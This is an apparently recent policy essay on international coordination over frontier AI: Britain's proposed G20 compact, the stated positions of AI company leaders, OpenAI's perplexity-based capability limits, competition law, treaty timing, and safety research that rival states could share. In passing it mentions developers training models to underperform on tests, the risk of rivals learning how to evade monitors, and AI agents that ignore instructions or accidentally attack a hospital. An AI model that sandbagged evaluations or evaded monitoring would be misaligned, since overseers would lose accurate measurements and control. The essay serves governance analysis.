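An open-source community avoids most of the problems of a joint laboratory. Its members don't need to protect the model weights or argue about who holds them, because anyone can download them. But China would share only what it is willing to publish, and could stop publishing its best models at any time, though the other members would keep those already released.

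### Britain's G20 compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe wrote that Burnham did not see AI as a priority. By 30 November, Burnham had made AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. He wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

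Burnham thinks the risk of disaster is rising. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also told a parliamentary committee that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

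The compact would have four aims, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*:

- people can intervene when an AI system departs from its goals;
- developers report risks and incidents;
- independent experts can evaluate the models;
- governments encourage useful applications and limit misuse.

The British institute will offer its expertise to other countries and publish proposed safety standards before the Miami summit. This could lead to a joint evaluation body, but Britain hasn't proposed a joint laboratory or an inspectorate. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, welcomed the initiative on 1 December and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners, according to El Balad's *كندا*.

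Burnham needs American and Chinese consent for a G20 agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a report by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure who suggests something closer to a "coalition of the willing". According to the report, Britain is unlikely to make any substantial move in Miami, and private talks will probably come first.

A coalition without the United States could agree on how to test models, share the cost of skilled staff and require reports from companies that sell in its markets. But it would have trouble getting early access to the models. Britain's testing institute is the best known and receives about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart does, yet Anthropic reportedly left it out of one round of tests.

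### What company leaders want, and what they have promised

A joint laboratory could relieve companies of the pressure to overtake one another and let them share the cost of computers. But they would lose their trade secrets, their independence and probably a large part of their profits. Some leaders also want to keep their own laboratories because they think they will be more careful than their rivals.

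Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that much depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that his company can influence other developers by setting an example. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages them to race by competing at the frontier. Both effects are probably real, but a company that believes its example influences others will see a merger as giving up that influence.

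Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been the clearest supporter of joint development. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other major company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and said he dreamed of an international body like CERN where the best minds would complete the final steps to AGI together. In his proposal, philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology was for.

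Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who pointed out that the promise was easy to make because nobody expected all the others to agree. Hassabis did not offer to put any of Google's chips or models into such a body, and the testing organisation he proposed in July is much more modest.

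In October, The Information reported that Sam Altman had described three possible paths to OpenAI's staff. Correio do Estado summarises them:

1. An international agency modelled on the IAEA sets standards and carries out inspections.
2. The leading laboratories join in something like CERN, which could make its models available to participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan.
3. One company builds AI that can improve itself, gets far ahead and stops everyone else from catching up. Altman spoke of melting the others' chips, probably as a figure of speech.

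Altman called the third path terrible and seemed to prefer the first. These were private remarks that unnamed people passed on, so they are some evidence of his preferences but don't bind OpenAI.

OpenAI went further in public on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a post calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The industry could relax these limits as safeguards improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Under the proposal, the first threshold would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

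OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512, and the cube root of 512 is 8, so the perplexity is 8. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

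Perplexity would suit a joint evaluation body in some ways, because it is a single number that testers could measure on secret text inside an enclave. But two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities, because one may have better tools, more computing time per answer or more training on particular tasks. Developers could also train a model to do worse on the test. OpenAI accepts some of these limits, since it wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

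In the post, OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and asked other developers to say the same. Outsiders could check the first promise, at least in part. The second is hard to enforce because OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether it was about to lose control.

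The proposal does not commit OpenAI to a merger. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company favors having several competing developers under common standards. It says its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and common limits would impose the same cost on its rivals. This is a good reason to believe that OpenAI sincerely wants the limits, and also a reason for rivals to examine where it would set them.

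### Would competition law allow it?

American competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing on what they will sell or when, and companies that break it may have to pay three times the damage they caused. An agreement to delay new models or cap their abilities could look like such a deal, even if its purpose is safety. A merger of the leading developers would be even harder to defend, because it would remove most of the competition in frontier AI.

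Joint research carries less risk under American competition law. Since 1984, courts have had to weigh the benefits of a research venture against its harm to competition, and a venture that notifies the government can limit any damages to the actual loss. Companies could probably use these rules to develop tests or monitoring tools together. The Defense Production Act also lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the companies a defence against competition claims.

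*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from these laws a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies that would set a common limit already have the best models and could use that limit to hold back a newcomer. The danger would be smaller if a public body set the limits and published its reasons, and if the exemption lapsed unless that body renewed it every year or two. The companies would still need the exemption to coordinate, even if they did not choose the terms by themselves.

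### Can a treaty keep up?

A new AI model can take months to develop, while governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty and put it into force. Because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, a compute limit that negotiators choose at the start of two years of talks could be far too loose by the end. China's estimated gap of six or seven months could disappear or double several times before anyone signed.

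Governments can move faster when they agree on less. China got 29 signatures in a year for an organisation with broad aims, and Burnham has set himself a year for the compact. He admitted that the world couldn't wait until November 2027 to act.

A treaty can also let its members change the technical details later. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, allows a large majority of members to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds everyone without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members adjust its compute limit in the same way. But a country that distrusts the others will be reluctant to let them tighten a limit on its most important technology, and the United States already objects to far weaker forms of outside control.

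### What could rivals work on now?

Rivals can start with joint research that makes both safer without making either much stronger. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether such research would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It argues that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable.

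By those standards, some of the ideas that governments have discussed look much safer than others:

| Subject | What a rival could gain from it | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of a serious incident | Almost nothing | Yes |
| How to run and score a test | A little testing skill | Yes |
| Network taps and other monitors | Knowledge of how to evade them | Yes, if both sides examine the design |
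| Secret questions about weapons | Dangerous knowledge, and clues to what the other side fears | No |
| Ways to make models more reliable | Better products and better weapons | Only some of them |
| Training a model together | The methods, and perhaps the weights | Not without much more trust |

Reliability is the hardest of these to classify. A method that stops an agent from ignoring its instructions makes a disaster less likely, but it also makes the agent more useful to an army. Rivals might share methods that prevent accidental attacks and withhold those that improve performance in general, although researchers often won't know at first which kind they have found.

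The incident channel is the obvious place to begin. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The country the agent came from could send the time of the attack, the addresses it used and advice on how to block it, without revealing how the model was trained.

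Triolo thinks even this modest arrangement would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side and hire technical staff to handle the messages. Without those reports, the American government might not learn that an American company's AI agent had shut down a Chinese hospital until China complained.
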